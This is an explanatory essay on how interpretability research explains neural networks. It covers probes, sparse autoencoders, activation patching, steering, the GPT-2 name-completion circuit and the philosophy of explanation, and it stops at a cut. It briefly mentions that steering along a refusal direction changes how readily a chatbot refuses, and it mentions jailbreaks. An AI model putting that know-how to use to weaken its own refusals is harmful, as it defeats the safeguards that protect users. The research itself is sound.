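# How Interpretability Research Establishes Explanations of Neural Networks, and What Is at Stake

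## Neural networks and the methods used to explain them

Interpretability research tries to explain how trained neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is an unusual kind of computer program, because engineers choose its general structure and a procedure for training it on examples, but the training determines how it does its job. Neural networks now translate text, read medical scans and run chatbots. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers can build these networks without understanding the resulting mechanisms, and almost never understand them.

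### What a network computes

An input, such as a photograph or a sentence, enters a network as a list of numbers. Each unit (or "neuron") in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The results go to the next layer, which does the same with different weights, and so on until the last layer gives the output.

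A neural network's weights are numbers learned in training, not chosen by hand, and fixed afterwards. Its activations are numbers it computes afresh for each input. Training usually begins with random weights. It then compares the network's output with the desired one, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats these steps over a vast number of examples.

Language models mostly use a design known as the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token's position, the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream and adds something to it:

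new stream = old stream + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes how much weight to give each of the tokens so far, which researchers call "attending" to a token, and brings over a transformed copy of the information there. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a block of ordinary neurons that works on each position separately. At the end, the network converts the stream at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

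GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each and over a hundred million weights, all of which anyone can download. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) repeats the researcher Chris Olah's comparison of studying a network to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where every instruction is visible but its purpose is not. Studying a network is, if anything, harder, because a compiled program usually started as source code that a person wrote and understood, and a network's weights did not.

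Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, so trying to explain a network by finding what each neuron represents tends to fail. One proposed reason, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features must share neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats this as still unproven for large language models. A network's computation also need not resemble a human's. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a clock face using a Fourier transform, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers recognised the strategy only in retrospect.

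### What the methods take in and give back

Attribution methods take a network, one input and one output, and return a score for each part of the input. The simplest kind, the saliency map, uses calculus to estimate how much the output would change if a given pixel changed very slightly. Others, such as LIME and SHAP, alter or hide parts of the input and record what happens to the output. All of these methods rank pixels or words by influence, but they do not show how the network computed the output from them.

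To build a probe, a researcher records a layer's activations on many inputs, labels each input with some property (such as whether a word is a noun or a verb), and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. The researcher then measures the classifier's accuracy on new inputs. If the probe is linear, it also provides a direction in activation space associated with the property. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the rest of the network uses it.

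A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It takes activations *h* from one place in a network, recorded over a large body of text, and learns to rewrite each one as a much longer list *z* that is nearly all zeros. A decoder *D* then rebuilds the activation by adding up a few entries from a learned dictionary, each in the amount that *z* gives. In its standard form, training minimises

‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

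where the left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, the right-hand term penalises heavy use of the dictionary, and λ sets the exchange rate between them. The product is a dictionary of directions, which researchers call features. (They use the same word for the property of the text that a direction supposedly represents, which causes a good deal of confusion.) A person, or another language model, names each direction by looking at the passages that activate it most. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to neuroscience: in the 1990s Olshausen and Field decomposed natural images in this way and got patterns that matched the activity of cells in the visual cortex surprisingly well.

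In ablation, researchers switch off a component and measure how much worse the network performs. They can do this by setting the component's output to zero or to its average over a reference set of inputs. The average is often better because later parts of the network may depend on a roughly constant contribution from that component.

In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on one input, stores an activation, and copies it into the same place during a run on a different input. The effect is *M*(ordinary run) − *M*(patched run), where *M* is a number computed from the output, such as the difference between the scores of two possible answers. If the two inputs differ only in a name, a large effect suggests that the patched component carries information about the name.

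Steering adds a chosen direction *v* to the activations while the network is running, changing *h* to *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. A common way to compute *v* is to subtract the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another. Barez and colleagues give the example of comparing prompts that a chatbot refuses with prompts that it answers, which yields a direction that strongly changes how readily the chatbot refuses. Researchers observe how steering changes the model's behaviour and have to infer from that what the direction represents.

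Circuit discovery combines such interventions into a search. It treats the network as a graph in which the nodes are components and the edges are the paths information takes between them. The researcher supplies prompts that elicit a behaviour and a measure of success, and the search returns a subgraph, called a circuit, that supposedly carries out the behaviour. The ACDC algorithm works backwards from the output, patching one edge at a time and removing each edge whose effect falls below a threshold. Edge attribution patching takes far less compute because it approximates the effects of all edges at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass. A newer approach replaces the MLPs with substitutes built from sparse features, which makes the nodes easier to interpret, and produces a separate graph for each prompt.

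### The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small

Researchers found the best-known circuit in a language model through this kind of work, done largely by hand. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues a text such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Here the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

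Predicting the correct name outright is a harder test than ranking it above the other name, since the model could also continue with "the" or "his". "Mary" received an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which counts a prediction as successful only if it is the single correct token, reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model. The circuit therefore explains how GPT-2 small assigns a higher probability to one name than to another, but not fully how it completes the sentence.

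A model can solve the task by finding the names, dropping any that occurs twice, and outputting the one left over. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 attention heads implement this procedure, and sorted them into seven groups.

| Group of heads | Where the heads attend in the example | Role that Wang and colleagues gave them |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | From "went" back to the first "John" | Copy information about "John" onto the next word |
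| Duplicate token heads | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | From the second "John" to "went" | Give the same signal by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | From the final "to" to the second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | From the final "to" to the earlier names, mostly "Mary" | Copy the name they attend to into the output |
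| Negative name mover heads | As the name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Varies from head to head | Move the name when the name movers are out of action |

The team found these groups by working backwards from the output. They made a second set of sentences with three unrelated names, so that no name was the obvious answer, and copied activations from those sentences into the originals along one route at a time. They named this refinement of activation patching "path patching". Three heads in the late layers, the name movers, pushed the answer most strongly towards "Mary". To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers passed names directly through the heads' weights and looked at which tokens the heads would promote. The input name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average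 head. They then found four heads that determine where the name movers attend. Patching those four shifted the name movers' attention back towards "John". The team found the remaining groups through similar steps.

Wang and colleagues then switched off all the name movers at once, but the gap between the two names fell by only 5% because eight other heads had taken over their function. The researchers guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them, but they didn't test this.

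To test the circuit as a whole, they replaced every attention head outside it with its average activation. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's gap between the names. In a tougher test, they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared their behavior. They still behaved alike when the researchers chose heads at random or removed a whole group at a time. But a search algorithm designed to find the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the two 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the original gap. The paper acknowledges this failure and another large omission from its explanation. The experiments left the MLPs running throughout, but the model can't do the task at all with every MLP after the first layer knocked out.

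Knowledge of the circuit suggested a way to make the model fail. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by discounting repeated names, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which the model rated the wrong name more likely from under 1% to 23%, while an extra mention of "John" did no harm. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

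The example has since become such a standard exercise that language models have memorized it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes a description of the circuit by OpenAI's GPT-5. The description gets the main groups of heads roughly right but credits the work to the AI company Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues worked at Redwood Research and Berkeley. An AI system that appears to rediscover this circuit may only be recalling it.

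### Why full access has not settled the matter

Researchers who study GPT-2 small, as Wang and colleagues did, can read every number the model computes and rerun it as often as they like with a single unit changed. Sharkey and colleagues describe this degree of access as impossible in biological systems, and Barez and colleagues draw the same contrast. Electrodes reach only a small share of the cells in a living human brain, and nobody can return a brain to the state it was in a second ago and run it again with one cell changed. Such access to a model requires having its weights. An outsider who can only send prompts to a company's model sees little besides the outputs.

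The advantage, though, is in gathering evidence, and the disputes are mostly about what the evidence means. Both fields share some problems. Polysemantic neurons occur in brains as well as in artificial networks, and recording more of them doesn't show what they represent. Interventions can change the computation that researchers set out to explain, as happened when the backup heads became active. There are also too many possible interventions to try them all. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, and Wang and colleagues could test only a sample.

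Researchers can also disagree about which score to use. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a smaller, cruder one that left out the negative and backup heads. The cruder circuit came closer to the full model's performance, missing it by 0.1 compared with 0.46 for the larger one. Tests that removed heads at random or by group favoured the larger circuit, but both did badly under the worst-case search. The choice between them depends on whether the goal is to match the model's performance or to include every head the model can use. Barez and colleagues find this problem across the field, where different methods use incompatible measures of success. They also find that papers often show hand-picked examples and skip simple baselines, and that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain.

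### How "mechanistic" became a contested word

Attribution methods and circuits come from research communities that for some years had little to do with each other. Explainable AI (XAI) grew out of demands from companies and researchers for the reasons behind particular decisions, and it relied heavily on attribution. It also has a much larger literature. When Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the Web of Science database for "interpretable machine learning", they found 4 works from 2014 and 960 from 2024. A search for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" returned 23 works from 2024. That is surely an undercount, since much of the work appeared on blogs and forums that such databases don't index.

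According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in 2020 in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers about image classification networks. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which were then the dominant interpretability method in computer vision but were increasingly doubted. The distinction was real and useful in that setting.

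In 2021 the same line of work, by then at Anthropic, moved to language models. Researchers in natural language processing had been probing and analysing such models since about 2016 and had held a popular workshop on the subject since 2018. The researchers who joined the newer effort often came from outside the discipline, and many were worried that advanced AI threatens human existence. Until mid-2023 they mostly published on forums or met at invitation-only events. When they began to appear at academic conferences, the older community complained, with some justification, that they were reinventing its tools.

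Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four current meanings of "mechanistic". In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic work identifies causal mechanisms inside the network that turn inputs into outputs, an idea with roots in the philosophy of science. More broadly, people apply the word to any study of a network's internals. It can also mean whatever the community around Olah's programme produces, or all interpretability research, now that the older community has adopted a label that attracts students and grants. The word is sometimes applied inconsistently. An influential 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the newer community, counted activation patching as mechanistic but not ROME, a model-editing method that uses activation patching. Researchers are also using gradients again, as a quick way to find circuits, although gradients are the basis of the saliency maps that Olah wanted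 to leave behind.

Recent surveys disagree about which methods count as mechanistic. Barez and colleagues require a method both to examine the network's internals and to intervene, which excludes probing on its own, whereas Kowalska and Kwaśnicka observe that many authors now class probing as mechanistic. Some researchers would go further and reserve the term for explanations that trace a complete causal path from input to output. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as an end-to-end account, but it seems unlikely to meet that standard because it leaves the MLPs unexplained.

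## Deciding what would count as an explanation

Whether the name-completion circuit, which leaves out the MLPs, explains anything depends on what an explanation has to contain. Philosophers of science have long debated this, and two of their answers shape how interpretability researchers describe their aims. One is that an explanation describes a mechanism, and the other is that it identifies causes, meaning things that someone could change to alter the result.

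### Mechanisms and handles

In *Thinking About Mechanisms* (2000), Machamer, Darden and Craver draw the first answer from neurobiology and molecular biology. They define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. To explain how a nerve cell fires, a biologist names the parts (ion channels, charged particles), says what they do (open, close, flow) and shows how each stage brings about the next. Mechanists mostly don't try to turn this into a strict test, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* notes that they prefer to describe how scientists use the idea.

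Under this definition, someone who claims that GPT-2 small has a name-completing mechanism has to name the parts, say what each one does, and show how the output of one becomes the input of the next, from tokens to logits. A list of important components is not enough. Wang and colleagues meet this requirement for the attention heads but assign no activity to the MLPs, so their account is closer to what mechanists call a sketch, a description with gaps that later work has to fill.

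Carl Craver, one of the three, later proposed in *Explaining the Brain* (2007) that a part belongs to a mechanism if changing the part changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes what the part does. The name mover heads meet both conditions, since patching them lowers the score for "Mary", and a sentence with different names makes them copy different names. A component that only supplies a constant would fail the second condition because it would do the same thing whatever the names were, even though removing it might wreck the model's performance.

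James Woodward gives the second answer in *Making Things Happen* (2003). On his account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, where an intervention is a change to X that affects Y only through X. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but holding its needle still would not prevent the storm. A successful probe provides the same kind of evidence as the barometer, since it shows that activations correlate with a property. Activation patching is closer to what Woodward requires. On his account, researchers must also specify the range of conditions under which the dependence holds, which papers on circuits often leave vague.

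The two accounts fit together well. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that a description of a mechanism is valuable largely because it shows people where to intervene. But Woodward's account is easier to satisfy. If adding a direction to a chatbot's activations at one layer makes it refuse more requests, the researcher has found a cause of refusal but may still not know what happens between that layer and the output.

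### Explaining the parts and explaining the whole

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, use the mechanist account to criticise most work in explainable AI. Researchers in the field usually start with a particular user's question and look for a method that suits it, an approach Kästner and Crook call "divide and conquer". They grant that this often works. LIME, for example, helps people judge which of two classifiers is better. But they argue that the answers don't combine into an understanding of the system. Each method captures one kind of information, much as an EEG records the brain's electrical activity but not its anatomy. Collecting more of this information won't show how the parts work together, which people need to know to predict what a system will do in unfamiliar conditions.

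One example is CLIP, an image model that learned to match pictures with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. An attribution method would correctly highlight the label but wouldn't explain why it outweighed the fruit. Researchers studying the network's internals found neurons that respond to both images and text, which makes the mistake easy to understand and predict.

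Kästner and Crook therefore suggest studying a trained network as biologists study an organism. Researchers would break a behaviour into sub-functions, assign each sub-function to a part, and then try to rebuild the whole from the parts. Their example is work on InceptionV1, an image classifier, that Olah and his colleagues published in the online journal *Distill*. That team generated the image that most strongly activated each neuron, sorted the neurons of the first five convolutional layers into families, and traced the weights backwards from the neurons that seemed to detect curves. They then tried to disprove that these neurons detected curves. The neurons might have recognised only a few particular curved objects, but they also responded to artificial curves with different fills and colours. Finally, the team set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following the algorithm they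 thought they had found, and got responses very similar to the original's. Their explanation of the circuit, which has about 50,000 parameters, takes only a few sentences. Simple edge filters combine into lines, and lines combine into curves.

This is strong evidence for the explanation of curve detection but weaker evidence for the larger promise, because curve detection is a small part of what an image classifier does. Kästner and Crook say that the explanations they want would capture a model's entire functional structure. But when they answer the objection that a model like GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, is too big to explain, they reply that patterns recur throughout a network and that fairly abstract descriptions will sometimes be enough. This reply is sensible, but it gives up much of the completeness that was supposed to set the approach apart. They also concede that networks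 differ in how far they can be broken into components, and that researchers can find out only by trying.

### A definition in four terms

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives the most careful definition of the field. It defines an explanation as mechanistic if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A "model-level" explanation covers the network but not the software around it. GPT-2 small produces probabilities, and a separate procedure picks a word from them. The circuit can help explain why "Mary" gets a high probability, but the word a user sees also depends on that procedure. The restriction matters more for products that combine a model with search tools, long written reasoning or other models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that model-level explanations may be of little help in understanding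 such systems, just as studying one bird may be of little help in understanding a flock.

An "ontic" explanation refers to things that really exist in the model. The paper's counterexample is that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. This account gives causes and steps, but the aether does not exist, so the explanation is not ontic. Explaining a network's behaviour by a "deception feature" would be the same mistake if the feature were only a name someone had given to a direction.

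A causal-mechanistic explanation follows the causes step by step with no gaps. Correlations don't qualify, nor do general laws on their own ("the rod expanded because metals expand when heated"), nor statements of purpose ("the heart exists to pump blood"). Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative name movers make the model's predictions less confident to avoid a high loss in training when those predictions are wrong. That may well be true, but it is an explanation by purpose. Their account of the circuit also leaves out the MLPs, which breaks the no-gaps condition, so either the field's standard example isn't a mechanistic explanation, or being one is a matter of degree.

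Finally, "falsifiable" means that the explanation makes predictions that could fail. The claim "these heads help with names" rules out almost nothing, whereas "the model discounts repeated names" implies that repeating "Mary" will cause errors, which Wang and colleagues could check.

### Whether networks contain explanations

An ontic explanation must be about something real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim that trained networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour, which they call ur-explanations. An ur-explanation is an idealised account of how the network handles a set of inputs, in terms of the structures it learned. By their definition, a researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it predicts the network's activations at every layer. Wang and colleagues used a weaker measure of faithfulness, which tested only whether the circuit's output matched the model's. An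 explanation that the small transformer adds by carrying digits, when it actually uses a Fourier transform, would predict every sum correctly but be wrong about how the network computes them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's main argument adapts one that philosophers use to defend belief in unobservable things such as electrons. If physics were far from the truth, its successful predictions would be a miracle, so physics is probably close to the truth. They apply this argument twice. First, networks predict new data well, so their internal structures probably correspond to structures in the world. Second, if a researcher's explanation predicts a network's activations layer by layer and holds up under interventions, it probably corresponds to what the network is doing.

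But not every network contains a tidy algorithm, and the argument is harder to apply to messier ones. Even a network that has simply memorised its training data has a complete account of what it does, which is the full record of the calculation for each input. The paper calls this the "straightforward explanation" and treats it as a proof that the input gives that output. But the paper also holds that to understand something is to compress it, and a table of unrelated answers has no description much shorter than the table itself. So a network that memorises has an explanation, but not one that helps anyone understand it.

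A network that relies on thousands of rules of thumb is a harder case, because it may also do well on new data. If the new inputs resemble the old ones, its success is no miracle, even though no single algorithm produces it. A researcher might explain each rule briefly, but the full account would still be too long for anyone to take in. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede in a footnote that some models memorise or use "bags of faulty heuristics". The original argument also has a well-known weakness. Nineteenth-century theories of light made excellent predictions but relied on the aether, which does not exist.

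The claim therefore works better as a hypothesis about a particular network and behaviour than as a fact about networks in general. The evidence for it is strongest for small mathematical tasks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that an explanation of modular arithmetic (adding as on a clock face) may meet their layer-by-layer standard, and that some other explanations do less well. They acknowledge that the whole field also depends on the conjecture that humans can understand most of what matters in these networks, but they don't argue that it is true.

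### Choosing between explanations

A valid explanation can still have competitors. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), a companion paper, starts with two teams that studied the same mathematical task and published contradictory accounts of how the same model performs it. Both accounts seemed sound. To help researchers choose between such explanations, the paper collects the qualities that philosophers have thought make an explanation more likely to be true.

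| Virtue | An explanation has it if it ... |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | makes the observed data probable |
| Precision | commits itself to a narrow range of possible data |
| Unification | connects many observations, beyond predicting each one separately |
| Consistency | contains no contradiction |
| Simplicity | involves few entities, a short description or a short program |
| Fruitfulness | predicts data that nobody had when they proposed it |
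| Falsifiability | makes predictions that could turn out wrong |
| Hardness to vary | gets worse with any small change |
| Lawfulness | appeals to general principles about networks |

Falsifiability is compulsory in this scheme, as is giving causes step by step. When researchers have to choose between valid explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi give most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and hardness to vary. They take the last of these from the physicist David Deutsch and define it mathematically. An explanation *E* is hard to vary if it sits at a local maximum of

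log *P*(data | *E*) − *k*(*E*)

where *k* measures complexity. In other words, no small edit to the explanation improves the balance between fitting the data and staying simple. This guards against rescuing a bad theory by adding an exception each time it fails.

Someone applying the formula still has to judge what counts as the data, and the choice between the larger and the cruder name-completion circuit depends on that judgement. Measures of simplicity also conflict. A standard sparse autoencoder keeps the number of dictionary entries in use at once low, so it measures simplicity by counting entities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that measuring the length of the whole description instead avoided some arbitrary splitting of features.

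There is also a question about whether simplicity is a sign of truth here at all. Training rewards low error, and a messy mechanism with low error does fine. If GPT-2 small really completes names by several overlapping methods, the most elegant account of it will be false. Fruitfulness seems a safer guide, because an explanation that predicts the results of experiments nobody had run has taken a risk and survived. (Whether it is useful for anything is a further matter.)

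By these standards, circuits do well on accuracy but badly on unification and lawfulness. Each one usually covers a single task, and few general principles predict which circuits a network will contain. Induction heads are an encouraging exception, since models appear to reuse them for many tasks. Sparse autoencoders have a different problem, which is that some of their features help to reconstruct the activations but barely affect the model's output. The paper compares cataloguing features to naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how any of them evolved.

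The authors think more highly of compact proofs, a method that uses an explanation of a network to prove a minimum accuracy for it. A better understanding of the mechanism gives a shorter proof and a tighter guarantee. But nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

### Name completion at three levels

Many disputes about explanations arise because people are asking different questions. In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between what a system computes and why, what algorithm it uses, and how that algorithm is physically implemented. A model's behavior on the name-completion task can similarly be explained in terms of its weights, its attention heads or the algorithm it uses.

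At the level of weights, four learned matrices determine what each head does, and they combine into two:

*W*_QK = *W*_Q *W*_Kᵀ and *W*_OV = *W*_O *W*_V

An attention head's *W*_QK matrix determines which tokens the head attends to, and its *W*_OV matrix determines what it writes into the residual stream. With these and the rest of the weights, anyone can calculate the exact score for "Mary", or what the score would be if one weight were slightly larger. The matrices can also be informative on their own. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the negative name movers' *W*_OV matrices, these heads promoted the input name into the top five tokens 98% of the time, against 12% for an average head, which confirms that they normally do roughly the opposite of copying. But a calculation for one sentence doesn't explain why the model does the same thing with other names, and neither would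 repeating it for 100,000 sentences.

An explanation in terms of attention heads describes where information goes and what would happen if part of the route were missing. On average, the name movers give "Mary" 59% of their attention, and the more attention they give a name, the more they raise its score. Looking at the heads also shows that the model detects repetition in two separate ways, which matters a great deal to anyone who wants to disable the behaviour.

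The algorithm (find the names, drop any that repeats, output the one left) explains why the model ranks "Mary" above "John", which is what most people would ask first. It applies equally to a person or a ten-line program that follows the same steps, and it ignores the difference between the model's two ways of detecting repetition because they do the same job. However, it leaves out the negative name movers, and it fails when both names occur twice. In that case the algorithm drops both names and has nothing left to output, but the model still ranked the right name higher most of the time. This is presumably because the heads shift attention by degrees instead of eliminating names entirely, which only the lower levels can show.

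Some questions need a different kind of comparison. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* is about why the model gets some ordinary prompts wrong. The algorithm can't explain those errors because it gives the right answer for every ordinary prompt.

### One true decomposition or several

If several levels are legitimate, it may be a mistake to look for one correct way to divide a network into parts. Williams and colleagues think much of the field makes this mistake, and they cite surveys that refer to finding the "true" features or "carving neural networks at their joints". This assumption affects how researchers interpret their results. When they train a sparse autoencoder with a larger dictionary, a feature often splits into several narrower ones, and there is no principled way to say which dictionary is right. Researchers usually treat this as a fault in the method, but Williams and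 colleagues suggest that there may be no single right dictionary.

Some researchers compare interpretability to biology, where one scientist studies an ecosystem, another an organ and a third the molecules in a cell. Each finds real mechanisms, and none has the only correct description. Philosophers call this view explanatory pluralism. On this view, researchers should judge a way of dividing a network into parts by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for their purpose. Someone trying to control a model's outputs may need different parts from someone trying to detect deception.

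The mechanist definition doesn't determine what counts as an explanation, because it doesn't specify how finely to divide a system. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, the philosopher Franklin-Hall (2016) argues that mechanists need to add constraints of some kind. For pluralists, much of the constraint comes from the researcher's purpose.

A realist can accept much of this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that the best explanation depends on the concepts and goals of the person who wants it, and that sparse autoencoders build in the assumption that features are sparse and linear. But they insist that the network has a definite causal structure that all these descriptions are about. If an explanation keeps predicting activations that it wasn't fitted to, the realist will say that it describes something real in the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also claim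 that the ur-explanation is unique, but successful prediction doesn't seem to establish that, because two different descriptions could both predict well.

People disagree less than they seem to, because they use "several decompositions" to mean two different things. A description in terms of heads and one in terms of weights can both be true, because they cover the same process at different levels of detail. But if one of the two contradictory mechanisms includes a step that the other rules out, they can't both be right, whatever purpose each explanation serves. Whether any evidence could decide between them is the separate problem of identifiability. Pluralism is convincing about how finely to divide a network, but it is no reason to be less strict about whether a causal claim is true. Williams and colleagues presumably agree, since they ask for decompositions that support intervention.

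In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticised mechanistic interpretability as reductionist, meaning that it tries to understand a complex system from its smallest parts upwards. Williams and colleagues reply that mechanisms exist at every level, and that the approach doesn't treat the lower ones as more important or more real. For example, a group of attention heads that moves names around is as much a mechanism as the multiplications inside one of those heads. This reply answers the criticism in principle, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that in practice researchers may find plenty of low-level mechanisms and still be unable to work up from them to the behaviour that people care about.

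### Explanations that are partly false

The three-step algorithm is not strictly true of GPT-2 small, but many useful scientific explanations are not strictly true either. Physicists explain the behaviour of gases by pretending that molecules take up no space. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), Will Fleisher argues that explanations of AI systems can work in the same way. LIME, for instance, replaces a complicated classifier with a simple linear formula that is roughly accurate for inputs close to the one being explained. The classifier doesn't contain this formula, but someone can still learn from the formula which parts of the input made a difference, as long as what it distorts doesn't matter to the question.

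This is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the ontic condition, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi class idealised accounts as "epistemic" when they don't correspond to anything in the model. A moderate reading would allow a description to omit and simplify details, but would require the parts that do the explaining to be real. By that standard, the three-step algorithm explains why the model prefers "Mary" to "John" in an ordinary sentence, because the model does have heads that detect repetition and heads that copy names. It doesn't explain what happens when both names repeat, because that depends on the very details the algorithm simplifies.

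Knowing which simplifications are harmless takes evidence, and Emily Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) helps show where that evidence has to come from. Sullivan considers scientists who use a network to learn about something else, such as skin disease. She argues that their understanding is limited less by the network's opacity than by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it models. A classifier that recognises skin cancer can add to medical understanding because doctors already know a good deal about how a lesion's appearance relates to the disease. No comparable knowledge supports a classifier meant to identify people's sexual orientation from their faces, and studying the classifier's internals wouldn't provide it.

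An interpretability researcher's explanation is a model of the network. A circuit diagram can be clear and still be a poor guide to the network if nobody has checked its arrows by experiment.

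## Wording a claim so that the evidence supports it

Even when researchers have tested every arrow in a circuit diagram, the results support only some claims about the network. Suppose that patching one attention head lowers the score for "Mary" on a set of test prompts. A paper could report only that effect, or it could also claim that the head moves names or that it belongs to the circuit for completing names. Both of these further claims go beyond the experiment, since a head can affect the score without moving anything, and "the circuit" implies that the network has only one.

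Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should first name their estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question. People often disagree about a result because they have different quantities in mind. For example, when researchers ask how well GPT-2 small completes names, the model scores higher if success means ranking the right name above the wrong one than if it means predicting the name outright.

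### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues sort questions about networks using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Its levels are association, intervention and counterfactual, and evidence from one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one. Their running example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests.

A question about association asks whether two things go together. A researcher collects prompts, notes which ones the chatbot refuses, and checks whether the activations *h* at some layer help to predict the outcome:

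*P*(refusal | *h*) ≠ *P*(refusal)

Refusal is decodable from a layer if someone who could see that layer's activations could guess whether the chatbot is about to refuse. This doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, or that the model represents refusal there.

A question about intervention asks what happens when someone changes something. The researcher overwrites the activations with a chosen value *h̃*, lets the rest of the network run as usual, and compares

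*P*(refusal | do(*h* := *h̃*)) with *P*(refusal)

where "do" indicates that the researcher set the value instead of waiting for it to occur. A difference shows that changing this layer in this way changes how often the chatbot refuses the prompts in the test. The experiment doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts that people design to get round a model's refusals).

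A counterfactual question is about a single case, such as what change to a chatbot's activations would have made it refuse a harmful request it complied with. This question can't be answered with an average over many prompts. If steering raises the refusal rate from 10% to 40%, the chatbot still answers most of the prompts, and the average doesn't show which ones. An answer to the counterfactual question applies only to that run. Extending it to other prompts requires a structural model, which specifies what depends on what and what stays fixed.

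Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable at present. That seems too pessimistic for claims about particular numbers in a particular run. Researchers can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation altered, and if the output involves no randomness, the result is the counterfactual. Medicine has no equivalent, because nobody can give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment. The pessimism is much more reasonable for claims about concepts. Anyone who says that a chatbot would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful has to specify which activations would then have been different, and there may be many candidates. Joshi and colleagues list the question of when activation patching gives a true counterfactual as an open problem.

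### Why a readable property may go unused

The most common mistake is to treat a successful probe as evidence about how the network uses the information the probe finds. Suppose an early layer detects that a request mentions weapons. This detection might affect the activations at layer 12 and cause the refusal by a separate route. A probe at layer 12 would then predict refusals very well, but overwriting those activations would not change whether the model refuses. The probe may even be detecting something else that correlates with refusal, such as the length of the prompt.

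Even if the network uses the property, the probe may have found the wrong direction. Many probes can be equally accurate on the same data while picking out different directions, and a researcher can't tell from accuracy alone which direction, if any, later layers use. To find out, the researcher has to change the activations along a candidate direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which a probe was highly accurate but steering along its direction didn't reliably change the model's behaviour.

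If steering a chatbot along a direction makes it refuse more often, that is not enough evidence to call the direction the model's "refusal variable". The name implies that the model itself uses the direction to decide when to refuse. But the direction might combine several concepts, or steering might push the network into a state that it never reaches by itself. It is a separate question whether an intervention shows that a part is sufficient or necessary for a behaviour.

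In most cases, researchers can keep the finding and change the sentence. These examples follow the patterns that Joshi and colleagues describe:

| Evidence | Wording that fits it | Wording that goes further |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The model represents refusal in this layer |
| Adding a direction produces more refusals | Adding this direction increases refusals on these prompts | This direction is the model's refusal variable |
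| Ablating some heads lowers accuracy | These heads affect accuracy on these prompts | These heads are the circuit for the task |
| A description predicts when an SAE feature activates | The description predicts activation on new text | The feature represents the concept in the description |

### How often the wording goes further than the method

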